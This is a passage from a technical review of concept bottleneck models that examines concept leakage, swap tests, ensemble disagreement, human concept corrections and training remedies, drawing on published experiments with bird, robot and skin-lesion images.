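The concepts a model relies on most can also be the ones it detects worst. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) flipped a share of the bird concept labels at random before training, then identified the concepts for each species whose accuracy fell by more than the average. For 189 of the 200 species, this group included all five of the concepts with the largest weights. With 40% of the labels flipped, concepts in this group were 39.6% accurate and the others 98.6%. Average concept accuracy was still 85.4%, but species accuracy had fallen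 from 74.3% to 4.0%.

The predictor may have drifted towards answering "absent", which would be a simpler explanation than Park and colleagues' suggestion that the hard-hit concepts are more ambiguous. Such a predictor would miss many of the concepts a species has and get nearly all the others right. The hard-hit concepts make up about 23% of the list, close to the share of concepts that a typical bird has. The concepts a species has are also likely to carry large weights for it. If so, poor recovery and high reliance would coincide in any model that answers "absent" too often.

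### Estimating the error without true values

Without concept labels, an auditor can treat the concept score as the probability that the concept is present. The expected size of the error is then

2 × |weight| × score × (1 − score)

because the error has size |weight| × (1 − score) if the concept is present and |weight| × score if it is absent. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), proposes a measure built in the same way. It works out how much the predicted label probabilities would change if the concept were present and if it were absent, and averages the two changes using the concept score. Unlike the formula, it accounts for all the classes at once.

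Both estimates fail when the model is confident but wrong. The white throat in the first table has an expected error of 0.36, a fifth of its actual error of 1.8. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) gives the example of a model that confuses pedestrians with red lights. If the model is always certain, its users cannot tell which predictions to distrust. One way around this is to compare several models instead of trusting one model's confidence.

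### Swapping parts between models

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained several concept bottleneck models on the same task and concept list, each from a different random seed. They joined the concept predictor of one model, g_b, to the label predictor of another, f_a, and measured the accuracy of f_a(g_b(x)). The swap loss is the accuracy of f_a with its own concept predictor minus its accuracy with g_b.

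Suppose one model gives species A a white-throat score of 0.95 and species B a score of 0.75, and a second model does the reverse. Each model always names the right species from its own scores, but always names the wrong one when given the other model's scores. If the scores reflected only whether the throat was white, swapping them would not change the predictions.

The researchers first tried this on simple pictures of a circle, square or triangle in one of three colours and two sizes, on the left or right. That gives ten concepts, and the task was to sort combinations of shape and colour into five classes. They trained five models jointly at each of three settings of the concept-supervision weight λ:

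| λ | Accuracy with own label predictor | Accuracy after swapping | Concept scores that match the labels | Accuracy of label predictor given true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% | 33.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 23.3% |

At λ = 0.01, the models still classify almost perfectly, but swapping lowers their accuracy to chance level (20%). Their concept scores match fewer labels than always answering "absent", which would match 60% because every picture shows exactly four of the ten concepts. Accuracy after swapping varies widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of about 24 points. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez explain that each model learns its own code, and a few codes happen to match.

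These values of λ may not carry over to other studies. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 on bird images, but they multiplied it by the sum of 112 concept losses. If the sweep used the average loss instead, as is common, their λ would be about 1.1 on the sweep's scale, where the swap did no damage.

A swap test needs only class labels, so it can show signs of a private code even when nobody has labelled the concepts. But it gives one result for the whole model and doesn't identify the concepts responsible.

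### Scrambling the concepts

If some classes usually have more concepts than others, a label predictor might rely on how many concepts are present rather than which ones. To check for this on the birds, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez gave each label predictor the true concept values and then scrambled them in two ways. In one test, they shuffled the concepts' positions, so that the value for "white throat" might go to the input for "hooked bill". This preserves the number of concepts present in each photograph. In the other, they shuffled each concept's values between photographs, which preserves how common each concept is but breaks up the combinations.

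Both tests cut species accuracy from at least 98% to about 0.5%, the level of guessing, so the label predictors were not just counting. But the tests don't measure recovery, because they bypass the concept predictor. Almost any label predictor with different weights for different concepts would also pass them.

The researchers called a concept unreliable if its predictor's balanced accuracy was below 60% or not clearly higher than shuffled data would give. None of the 112 bird concepts was unreliable, and their balanced accuracy averaged 91%.

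### When five predictors disagree

A concept that is reliable on average can still fail on a particular photograph. To find such cases, the researchers ran all five bird concept predictors on each photograph and measured their disagreement about each concept:

disagreement = H(average of the five probabilities) − average of the five H(p)

Here H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer with probability p. Subtracting the second term removes the uncertainty common to the predictors. If all five give 0.5, the disagreement is zero. It approaches its maximum of 0.69 when about half give a probability of 1 that the concept is present and the rest give 0.

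On one photograph of a Groove-billed Ani, an all-dark bird, the five predictors gave "grey leg" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. Their average, 0.52, has an uncertainty of 0.69, while the five separate uncertainties average 0.22. The disagreement is the difference between these, 0.47. The model labelled the bird a Shiny Cowbird, another all-dark species. Judging by its loss on the photograph, it gave the right species a probability of about 20%.

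To see how much the leg mattered, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez replaced all five leg scores with their average and recalculated the disagreement about the species. The disagreement fell by 0.18, one of the largest effects of any single concept in the experiment. This test combines reliance with a sign of poor recovery, for one concept on one photograph, and needs no concept labels. A concept scores high only if the predictors disagree about it and the predicted species depends on it.

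The researchers conclude that the leg concept alone flipped the label, but their evidence doesn't show this. The predictors' probabilities for an "all-purpose" bill were 0.03, 0.42, 0.95, 0.03 and 0.93, almost the same split as for the leg concept. Legs and bills are far apart on a bird, so the similarity suggests that each predictor inferred a species and scored both parts to match it. If so, correcting the leg score alone might leave the label wrong.

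Across all the photographs, disagreement about the concepts averaged only 0.033, but disagreement about the species averaged 0.305, because small differences over many concepts add up in the label predictor. The two kinds of disagreement were strongly correlated (rank correlation of 0.93), and photographs with more disagreement about the species were more often misclassified (correlation of −0.46 between disagreement and correctness). High disagreement is therefore a useful warning of error, but low disagreement is only weak evidence that a prediction is correct, since all five predictors can make the same mistake.

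### Penalising reliance on unreliable concepts

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also tried to remove the problem through training, in two steps. First, they trained each concept predictor with five label predictors instead of one, and hid a random 20% of the concepts from each label predictor at every training step. A private code then helps only if all five can use it, even with parts of it missing.

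They then continued training with a penalty on relying on unreliable concepts:

unreliability = (1 − balanced accuracy) + disagreement

penalty = 0.1 × average over images of Σ (unreliability × sensitivity)

The sum runs over the concepts. Sensitivity is how fast the label loss changes with a concept's score, averaged over the five label predictors. Each term multiplies reliance by a measure of poor recovery, as the error passed on does. A concept with 65% balanced accuracy and a disagreement of 0.10 has an unreliability of 0.45, fifteen times that of a concept with 97% balanced accuracy and no disagreement.

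On the simple pictures with λ = 0.1, training with five label predictors raised accuracy after swapping from 26.1% to 48.6%. Adding the penalty raised it to 50.5%, a gain much smaller than the spread between pairs, which was over 20 points. The penalty left the match between concept scores and labels at 62.3%, but it raised the label predictors' accuracy when they were given true concept values from 48.2% to 55.7%. On the birds, the penalty lowered species accuracy from 71.4% to 69.2% and average balanced concept accuracy from 90.9% to 89.6%.

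The formula may explain in two ways why the penalty helped so little. First, the sensitivity of the label loss to a concept's score is proportional to the errors in the predicted class probabilities, so it is close to zero when a model is confident and right, even if the model puts large weights on unreliable concepts. The models trained on simple pictures were nearly always right, so there was probably little to penalise. Second, on the birds, balanced accuracy had a standard deviation of only about three points across concepts, so the penalty discouraged reliance on all of them almost equally.

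### Why the birds pass

The models trained on birds lost almost no accuracy in the swap test. With λ = 1, species accuracy was 70.7% with a model's own label predictor and 70.2% after swapping. One weak concept predictor scored between 66% and 68% with every label predictor, including its own, so differences in accuracy came mainly from the concept predictors rather than from mismatched codes. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez conclude that concept detection on the birds is mostly reliable.

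The swap result shows that these models share a code, but the class-level labels are enough to provide one, because every model trains on the same list of concepts for each species. Two concept predictors that recognise the species and output its list would be interchangeable, so swapping can't reveal a shortcut that both models take.

Nor can the test for unreliable concepts. Suppose a model names the right species 70.7% of the time and otherwise picks a bird that shares 80% of the true bird's labels, as in the earlier calculation. If each species has a fifth of the concepts, the wrong list still contains half of the bird's present concepts and correctly omits 87.5% of the absent ones, a balanced accuracy of about 69%. Overall, the model would reach

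0.707 × 100% + 0.293 × 69% ≈ 91%

which is the average that the researchers measured. The 80% is an assumption, so the close match is partly luck, but balanced accuracy of this size clearly doesn't require detecting any concept separately. Models trained on class-level labels match image-level ones much less well, as Saralajew and colleagues found.

*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) supports this caution, finding that parts of ordinary networks can work well together even when they represent very different information. One experiment joined the front of a network that sorted images by colour to the back of one that recognised digits by shape. On images where colour and digit always matched, the combination was more accurate than the digit network alone. The experiment used a trained layer to translate between the two parts. The concept swap has no such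 layer, so it is a stricter test. In the bird models, however, training on the same labels already provides much of the alignment that such a layer would. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes such misleading matches to tests that don't account for which input changes each model ignores.

Fixing a correct label predictor in advance doesn't guarantee good concepts. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study models with such a predictor that reach high label accuracy despite poor concepts. For instance, if the rule is "exactly one of white throat and hooked bill", a model that swaps the two concepts still gets every label right.

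A better test would use images in which the concept doesn't match the species, such as the synthetic blue jay with a yellow crown. Predictors that share the shortcut would still give similar scores on these images, so an auditor has to compare the scores with the crown in the picture. The true values in the per-concept table should also come from the individual images. If they come from class-level labels, a model that recognises the species and outputs its listed concepts will appear to pass on no error.

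## What happens when a person corrects a badly detected concept?

Correcting a concept score improves a prediction only if the label predictor uses the new value as the person intends, so correction is a practical test of how the model uses the score. In the earlier example of two white-throated species, birds of species A had a throat score of 0.95 and birds of species B had 0.75. Suppose a person sees that a bird of species B has a white throat and sets the score to 1. The throat's weight is 40 higher for A, and the species are equally likely at 0.85, so A now leads by 40 × 0.15 = 6. Although the new value is accurate, the model switches from the right species to the wrong one, with 99.8% confidence.

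Correcting concepts tests the label predictor more than the concept predictor. A label predictor trained on true concept values will respond sensibly to corrections even if the concept predictor's outputs are no better than chance. A model may therefore detect concepts badly even if true corrections make it more accurate across many images. If its accuracy falls instead, something is wrong with how it uses the concept scores.

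### The first correction experiments

To simulate a person who never makes mistakes, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concept scores with the dataset's labels. On the knee X-rays, they corrected the findings in a fixed order chosen using separate images. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the typical error in the severity grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

The independently trained model had the lowest error once all ten findings were correct, though it did slightly worse than the others without corrections. Its label predictor had learned from true concept values, the same kind of values a correction supplies. A jointly trained model with a very small concept-supervision weight (0.01 instead of 1) got slightly worse when the researchers corrected its concepts. They concluded that label accuracy and concept accuracy aren't enough to predict how well corrections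 will work.

They also couldn't explain why corrections helped less when the label predictor was a single linear layer instead of a three-layer network. One plausible reason is that the grade depends on combinations of findings, which a linear layer can't represent, so it would make errors even if every concept value were correct.

Most of the bird models use unbounded scores, which have no obvious value for "present", so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of a concept's training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and skipped parts that weren't visible. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups, partly because they chose the groups at random. Shin and colleagues later found that the best way to choose which concepts to correct varies with the training method and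 the data.

Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because they assumed that people make no mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike. With class-level labels, every correction comes from the list of concepts for the bird's true species, so it gives the model information about the species even if this particular bird looks different.

### Robots with a known rule

Nobody knows exactly how the labels depend on the concepts in most real datasets, so it is hard to tell why a correction failed. Skirzyński and colleagues built their robot task to avoid this problem. The models sort robots into "Glorps" and "Drents", and a score decides each robot's type:

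score = 6 × (how many it has of closed mouth, round body, round head, antennae and triangular ears) + 8 if its feet are pointed − 3 if it has knees − 2 if it has elbows − 16.5

A robot with a positive score is almost always a Glorp, and one with a negative score is almost always a Drent. Elbows count towards the score but are not on any of the concept lists the researchers took from the rule. The models receive pictures of only 32 × 32 pixels, in which knees are so hard to see that the concept predictor detects them no better than chance.

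The researchers tried five concept lists. The "true" list has the seven concepts in the rule other than elbows. The "discovered" list is what annotators might write after seeing a limited sample, and has six specific foot shapes in place of "pointed feet". The third list has the same concepts as the discovered list, but CLIP labels them. A language model wrote the fourth list, and the fifth consists of single words ranked by CLIP.

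They also compared four designs. The standard model trains its label predictor on true concept values, except on the three machine-made lists, where it follows Oikarinen and colleagues' design. The others are a concept embedding model, a probabilistic model that represents each concept by a distribution over vectors, and an energy-based model, which predicts the label from the image until someone corrects a concept, and from the concepts after that.

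Corrections came from the true values, from a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept, or from a language model that looked at a larger picture. The researchers corrected a robot only if the answers had more than a 20% chance of changing its predicted type. This table shows accuracy before correction and after correcting every concept on those robots with true values:

| Concept list | Standard | Concept embedding | Probabilistic | Energy-based |
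|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 84.5% → 92.0% | 84.2% → 89.2% | 86.8% → 90.2% | 87.3% → 91.0% |
| Discovered | 77.6% → 85.7% | 85.8% → 87.6% | 86.1% → 86.1% | 74.0% → 84.3% |
| Discovered, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% → 53.6% | 84.8% → 84.8% | 82.1% → 73.8% | 83.8% → 72.9% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% → 64.1% | 85.3% → 85.2% | 83.0% → 68.7% | 84.5% → 70.5% |
| Words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% → 68.4% | 83.8% → 83.7% | 84.9% → 71.2% | 85.4% → 72.7% |

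An ordinary network without concepts scored 88%. With the true list of concepts, every design scored below that before correction and above it after. With the machine-made lists, correcting concepts to their true answers never raised scores and usually lowered them a lot.

### The knees

Most of the standard model's gain on the true list comes from one concept, knees. For example, a robot with flat feet, no elbows and three of the five features worth 6 points scores 18 − 16.5 = 1.5 without knees and is a Glorp, but with knees it scores −1.5 and is a Drent. Most robots score so far from zero that knees don't change their class. In close cases, though, the model multiplies a negative weight by a knee prediction that is effectively random.

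Under the rule, if all body parts are equally common, a model with true values for the seven concepts but no information about elbows can classify about 93% of robots correctly. If its knee values are random, that falls to about 84%. The measured accuracies were close to these estimates: 92.0% with corrections and 84.5% without. Correcting at most one concept per robot was enough to reach 91.8%.

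Skirzyński and colleagues then trained a version in which the weight on knees could not be negative. A developer might reasonably impose this, since both types of robot can have knees and the model can't detect them. The weight became zero, and training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, a loss small enough to pass a standard check. Before any corrections, the constrained model was more accurate than the original because it no longer used the random knee predictions. But correcting every concept raised its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the original, which was then the more accurate model.

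The researchers warn that a constraint like this can remove the benefit of correction. It does here, but most of that benefit came from fixing errors the knee weight had caused. Under the rule, a model that ignores knees can still reach about 91%. Using the knee answers would do better than ignoring them only if they were right more than about 90% of the time. Keeping the weight makes sense only if reliable people will check the knees in most of the close cases.

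The problem also depends on how the model learned its weights. If the label predictor had trained on the concept predictor's outputs, as in sequential training, it would probably have learned to ignore knees without being forced to. Correcting the knees would then have achieved little.

In the probabilistic model, correcting an undetectable concept can have almost no effect. A correction replaces the concept's vector with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". Training separates these two vectors only as far as the concept predictor can distinguish the two cases, so if it can't, they end up nearly identical. Skirzyński and colleagues showed this with a second rule, under which 87.5% of robots are Glorps and only the mouth, feet and knees matter. Correcting one concept per robot to its true value raised the standard model's accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2%. The probabilistic model stayed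 at 87.5% because it still classified every robot as a Glorp.

### Why equally accurate helpers differ so much

The expert recovered 42% of the possible gain, while the equally accurate language model recovered just 11% because it could only guess about knees. Replacing a coin flip with an answer that is right 80% of the time removes 60% of the errors. With one correction per robot on the true list, the expert raised accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6%, which is 56% of the gain from perfect answers.

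The language model replaced one set of chance-level answers with another, and accuracy fell slightly to 83.9%. Swapping the two helpers' knee answers reversed the results, giving 88.5% accuracy with the language model and 84.0% with the expert. Swapping their answers on any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

Accuracy also fell when the expert gave more help, from 88.6% with one correction per robot to 86.0% when the expert answered every question, because a fifth of the answers were wrong and many of those replaced scores that had been right. A person should therefore correct only the concepts that they can judge better than the model can. The language model was a small one, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and a stronger one might well detect the knees. But any helper that fails on the same concept as the concept bottleneck model will be of little use, however accurate it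 is on average.

### A concept that isn't on the list

The discovered list covers only the six foot shapes that appeared in training, while the test robots have ten. For the 40% of robots with an unfamiliar shape, the right answer to every foot question is "no". Nobody can tell the model that a robot's feet are pointed, because the list has no concept for that shape.

After full correction, the standard model classified 77% of these robots and 92% of the others correctly. With the true list, the figures were 91% and 93%. The rule also gives about 77% if the label predictor treats an unfamiliar foot as halfway between flat and pointed. The corrected model was about two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network.

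The other three designs pass on information beyond the listed concepts, so they could in principle make up for the missing one, but none of them beat the ordinary network either. The concept embedding model came closest. A probe trained on its vectors for robots with unfamiliar feet told pointed feet from flat ones 99% of the time, but a probe trained only on the familiar shapes was right between 30% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. The vectors contained the missing information, but in a form that the label predictor had not learned to use.

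### When true answers make the model worse

With CLIP's labels, correcting up to one concept per robot reduced the standard model's accuracy from 71.9% to 60.8%, and correcting all of them reduced it to 53.6%. Errors in CLIP's labels could explain this, since the model's "round head" score may not represent whether the head is actually round. Or replacing the score may remove other information that the label predictor was using.

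Skirzyński and colleagues separated these explanations with a control in which they "corrected" each model with its own answers. If the predicted probability of a round head was above 0.5, they entered "present", and otherwise "absent". This changes no answers, but it replaces a graded score with an extreme one. In the throat example, the model's own answer is "present" for both species, so entering it would make the model classify every B as an A.

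This table shows the change in the standard model's accuracy on the corrected robots, in percentage points, averaged over correcting up to one, three and all concepts:

| Concept list | Model's own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Discovered | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Discovered, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

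The zeros result from the design, because the standard model already passes on yes-or-no values for those two lists. On the machine-made lists, substituting the model's own yes-or-no answers causes most or all of the damage that substituting the true values causes. The researchers conclude that these models rely on leakage, which any correction removes.

If a model does worse when given its own answers, that doesn't by itself show that its concepts are meaningless. On the true list, the concept embedding model lost 16.4 points when it received its own answers but gained 18.0 with true ones. Replacing its scores hurt performance, but whether the answers were true mattered even more. With CLIP's labels, it hardly mattered whether the answers were true, as true answers were between 3.4 points worse and 4.1 points better than the model's own, depending on the design.

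The control does not rule out another explanation for why a person's corrections make such a model less accurate. Setting scores to extreme values can also produce combinations that were absent from the label predictor's training data, which could lower accuracy even without leakage.

The same thing happens on real images. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a model trained on human concept labels with one built to Oikarinen and colleagues' design, on skin lesions and on photographs of 25 bird species with image-level labels:

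| Images | Concept labels | No correction | Up to one concept | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Human | 69.0% | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| Skin lesions | CLIP | 69.7% | 62.4% | 68.8% |
| Birds | Human | 39.6% | 43.6% | 70.6% |
| Birds | CLIP | 84.8% | 83.6% | 44.5% |

The CLIP-labelled bird model leads by a wide margin on label accuracy, but it loses 40 points when all its concepts are corrected. The bird results come from a single training run, but the effect is large. Park found the same pattern on CIFAR-100. With few concept labels available, Oikarinen and colleagues' design started out more accurate than Park's model but fell behind after a few corrections.

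Models with machine-made labels don't always fail this test. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that raising the scores of concepts labelled present improved accuracy from 81.74% to 87.06% on ImageNet and from 76.46% to 83.16% on the birds. A moderate increase worked best. On the birds, it fixed 60.67% of the errors but made 9.92% of the correct predictions wrong. The gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled which concepts to raise, so the model connects particular scores with particular classes. But if the labels came from a detector queried only with concepts from the right class's list, the corrections partly revealed the right class.

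### Does leakage always spoil corrections?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that an accurate model needs information beyond its listed concepts, because the list usually leaves out something relevant, but that training can also teach the model to use corrections. In one experiment, an ordinary bird classifier was not trained to detect concepts, but during training it also had to name the species after 22 of its internal values had been replaced with true concept values. Correcting those values later improved its predictions.

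This is good evidence that corrections can be useful even when a model has leakage. It also shows why useful corrections are limited evidence of recovery, since this model learned to use true concept values without being trained to predict them. Its own values came to match the concepts to some extent, with an average AUC of about 81%, compared with about 94% for the same study's concept bottleneck models.

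People rarely correct every concept, and correcting only some can make a prediction worse even when the weights are sensible. Suppose species A should lead by 0.5, but one concept error adds 1.5 to its lead and another subtracts 1.5. The errors cancel, so the model correctly predicts A. If a person fixes only the first error, A trails by 1.0 and the model predicts the wrong species.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured how often partial corrections raise the average loss above its level with no corrections. They built models to identify bird species, with 50 concepts and a bypass, and trained them to predict well once every concept was correct. Correcting every concept slightly reduced the loss, but in 91.2% of randomly chosen correction orders, the loss rose above its starting level at some point.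 Most of these rises must have been tiny, because the largest for each model averaged only 0.0054. Harm was more common when the concept list left out more of what determines the species. Penalizing harmful steps during training reduced the share of affected orders to 51.4%.

### What real people do

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated corrections. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) instead studied corrections made by people. Twelve dermatology clinicians each diagnosed ten skin images with the help of a concept bottleneck model, and 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Participants could change concept scores with sliders, which updated the predicted label.

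People's changes often made the concept values more accurate, but the models' predictions mostly didn't improve. The exception was a blackjack model that the researchers had deliberately made inaccurate by training it on different designs for the aces and sevens. In the skin study, only 14 of the 93 changes altered the predicted diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models gave most weight to concepts other than the ones people chose to correct.

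That may be right, but only 7 of the clinicians changed any scores. The researchers classed 45 of the 93 changes as adjustments, rather than corrections, by people who were unsure of the right value or wanted to see how the model would respond. Such changes can teach a person how the model works without improving its prediction.

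## Can training close the gap, and does all of it need closing?

Most remedies for concept bottleneck models try to reduce leakage. Reducing leakage can make corrections more reliable, but a concept score without leakage can still be wrong about the image or depend on the wrong part of it. Researchers have tested only some of these remedies for recovery and grounding as well as accuracy and leakage.

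### Passing on only "present" or "absent"

In 2022, Havasi and colleagues proposed converting each concept score to a yes-or-no value before it reaches the label predictor. One version predicts the concepts one after another, so its prediction for "white belly" can depend on its prediction for "white throat". This lets the model use correlations between concepts without giving the label predictor scores between yes and no.

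*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared this yes-or-no version with a standard jointly trained model on small pictures of clothing in ten classes. With a list of eight concepts, a classifier given the true concept values labels only 60% of the items correctly. The standard model reached 91.2%, so about 31 points of its accuracy came from something other than the listed concepts. The yes-or-no model reached 52.3%. Adding three concepts about seasons made the list complete, and the standard model then reached 92.0% and the yes-or-no model 90.7%. Yes-or-no values therefore lowered accuracy only slightly once the concepts determined the label, after lowering it greatly with the incomplete list.

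On the bird photographs, the yes-or-no model took 14 times as long to train as the standard model and identified the species correctly 67.0% of the time, compared with 73.8%. Its concept accuracy was 94.2%, against 80.9% for the standard model, which did about as well as always answering "absent" would. But each species has one set of concept labels, so a model could reach 94.2% largely by recognising the species. Alshami and colleagues' swapped attributes are a better test of recovery. Three of their six models pass yes-or-no values to the classifier, and none of the six detected the new attribute more than 34% of the time.

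### Limiting what each score contains

Almudévar and colleagues try to remove the extra information from the score itself. During training, they add a penalty proportional to

(score − target)²

where the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Suppose two species both have white throats, and the model gives one a throat score of 4 and the other a score of 2. Both scores correctly mean "present", but each is one unit from its target, so the model pays for the difference. Almudévar and colleagues also add random noise to the scores during training, which hides small differences that survive the penalty.

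The table shows the effect of increasing the penalty. "Unlisted information" is how much the scores reveal about attributes missing from the concept list, beyond what the true concepts reveal, as a share of the uncertainty about those attributes.

| Penalty | Robot arm: unlisted information | Robot arm: label accuracy | Birds: unlisted information | Birds: label accuracy | Birds: concept accuracy |
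|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% | 96.3% |
| Low | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% | 96.3% |
| Medium | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% | 96.1% |
| High | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% | 95.8% |

On the robot arm pictures, the strongest penalty removes all the unlisted information, and label accuracy falls to about the level of the yes-or-no models. The low setting removes well over half of the unlisted information but lowers accuracy by only seven points, so a label predictor can still make good use of what remains. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, even the strongest penalty reduces unlisted information only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult when images vary widely.

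Low and medium penalties gave the best results when people corrected some but not all of the concepts. Choosing the penalty strength is harder in practice because nobody can measure information about unlabelled attributes. The researchers suggest using other measures as a guide, including the oracle impurity score, which rose and fell with unlisted information across the models they compared.

The penalty doesn't require the score to come from the right evidence. A model that recognised the species and gave every listed concept a score of exactly 3 or −3 would incur no penalty under class-level labels. Almudévar and colleagues tested concept accuracy, leakage and corrections, but not which part of the image each score depends on.

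### Better labels and marked regions

Models that get their concept labels from another model have a more basic problem, which is that those labels can be inaccurate. Using CLIP's ratings as concept scores, *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports 75.84% classification accuracy on the birds but 24.43% concept accuracy. Always answering "absent" would score far higher on yes-or-no concept labels, so the low concept accuracy may partly reflect the scoring rule or the threshold. Even so, the ratings could not be used to tell what the pictures showed.

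Srivastava and colleagues address this with labels from an object detector, and they let only a few concepts count towards each class so that less stray information reaches the label. Yan and colleagues go further and train the model on where each concept appears. Their concept predictor divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid and gives every cell a value for each concept. The concept score is the average of those values, so the map shows how the score is made up. People mark the relevant region in training images, and three extra losses use those marks:

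- The features inside a marked region must match their own concept better than any other concept.
- The concept's values must be positive inside the region and negative outside it.
- Disturbing the region must lower the score more than disturbing another part of the same object.

The finished model needs only the image. Yan and colleagues compared it with twelve other designs on six collections of images with marked regions. They measured recovery by mean average precision, which is 100% if every image that shows a concept ranks above every image that doesn't. A random ranking scores about the concept's base rate. For location, they adapted Huang and colleagues' test and counted how often a box around the map's most active point touched the marked part. Each cell below gives recovery, then location, in per cent:

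| Images | Standard joint model | Almudévar and colleagues | Oikarinen and colleagues | Srivastava and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (PACO-LVIS) | 46 / 45 | 54 / 47 | 11 / 56 | 37 / 30 | 88 / 83 |
| Pascal-Part | 72 / 60 | 86 / 59 | 42 / 58 | 81 / 57 | 90 / 90 |
| Monuments | 51 / 50 | 71 / 59 | 21 / 64 | 40 / 45 | 81 / 91 |
| Synthetic birds | 73 / 70 | 93 / 75 | 23 / 67 | 89 / 62 | 99 / 99 |
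| Bird photographs (CUB) | 32 / 53 | 29 / 36 | 18 / 34 | 20 / 22 | 32 / 98 |
| Celebrity faces | 69 / 86 | 71 / 86 | 40 / 91 | 27 / 18 | 73 / 100 |

Labels from the object detector gave better recovery than Oikarinen and colleagues' CLIP-based labels on five of the six collections, but worse location on all six. The detector's boxes supply the concept labels, and Srivastava and colleagues also train on images cropped to a single box, with that box's concept as the target. This discourages a score from responding to other parts, but the location results suggest that the effect doesn't carry over well to whole images. The test counts any concept that a model has dropped from its list as a miss, which may explain some of the low figures. Limiting the information in each score improved recovery over the standard joint model on five collections, but did not consistently improve location, which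 fell from 53% to 36% on the bird photographs.

Yan and colleagues' model locates concepts correctly on the bird photographs 98% of the time, but recovers them no better than the standard model does. When they removed all three region losses, location accuracy on those photographs fell from 98.4% to 17.8%, while recovery went from 32.0% to 32.8%. On the other five collections, removing the losses lowered recovery by at most 2.5 points. Training the model to locate concepts therefore did very little to help it recover them, so its large lead in recovery on some collections must come mostly from other parts of the design.

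The location figures are also too favorable, because the researchers trained the same maps that the test examines. Removing the region is a stronger test, because a map's cells can draw on evidence from elsewhere in the picture. Yan and colleagues removed regions using a different procedure from the one used in training, and measured how far each score fell in standard deviations. The average fall ranged from 0.20 to 3.26 across the collections, compared with at most 0.21 for removing an unrelated part. Training without the loss that disturbs regions reduced this range to 0.10 to 0.84 but hardly changed the location figures. A map can therefore point to the right part even when the score depends on that part only weakly.

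Region supervision lowered label accuracy by at most 0.3 points in the same comparison. The main extra work is drawing the regions, and it can be modest. With concept labels and regions for only 5% of the training images, the model located concepts 68% to almost 100% of the time, better than every other design on every collection.

These experiments test recovery and grounding but not leakage. The model identified 86.0% of the birds even though its scores ranked the concepts poorly. In Saralajew and colleagues' test, the workers' own judgements were enough to identify only 37.5%. The comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that scores based on the right region can still carry a lot of other information about the species.

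### Treating detection and leakage together

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, combine two changes in a model that takes both pictures and text. The first is a loss based on concept-to-label leakage:

leakage loss = ([I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))²

Here ĉᵢ is the concept's score, cᵢ is its true value and y is the label. Earlier measures sorted scores into bins, which does not produce a smooth quantity that training can reduce, so the researchers estimate the mutual information from smooth curves. Because the difference is squared, the loss also penalises a score that is less informative about the label than the true concept. But the loss compares only amounts of information, so a "hooked bill" score that actually tracked throat colour would incur no penalty if throat colour were equally informative about the species.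 The model therefore still needs a separate concept loss.

The other change replaces the linear label predictor with one that learns a curve for each pair of concept and class. Each class's total is the sum of its curves' values. A concept's contribution can then level off once its score is high, and people can still plot and read the curve. This only partly addresses one cause of leakage, a label predictor too simple for the task. If a concept is strictly yes or no, its curve has two points, and a straight line fits them equally well. A sum of separate curves also can't express a rule such as "exactly one of white throat and hooked bill".

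On news articles with photographs, the curves halved the error in the concept scores, from 0.220 to 0.107, and reduced leakage from 0.208 to 0.145. In a separate comparison, the leakage loss reduced leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, but accuracy fell from 98.18% to 97.97%. The full model was the only one of four designs that kept improving as the researchers corrected more concepts.

The results are less clear on a reduced bird task with 15 species:

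| CLIP network | Model | Label accuracy | Error in concept scores | Concept-to-label leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Independently trained | 66.2% | 0.121 | 0.032 |
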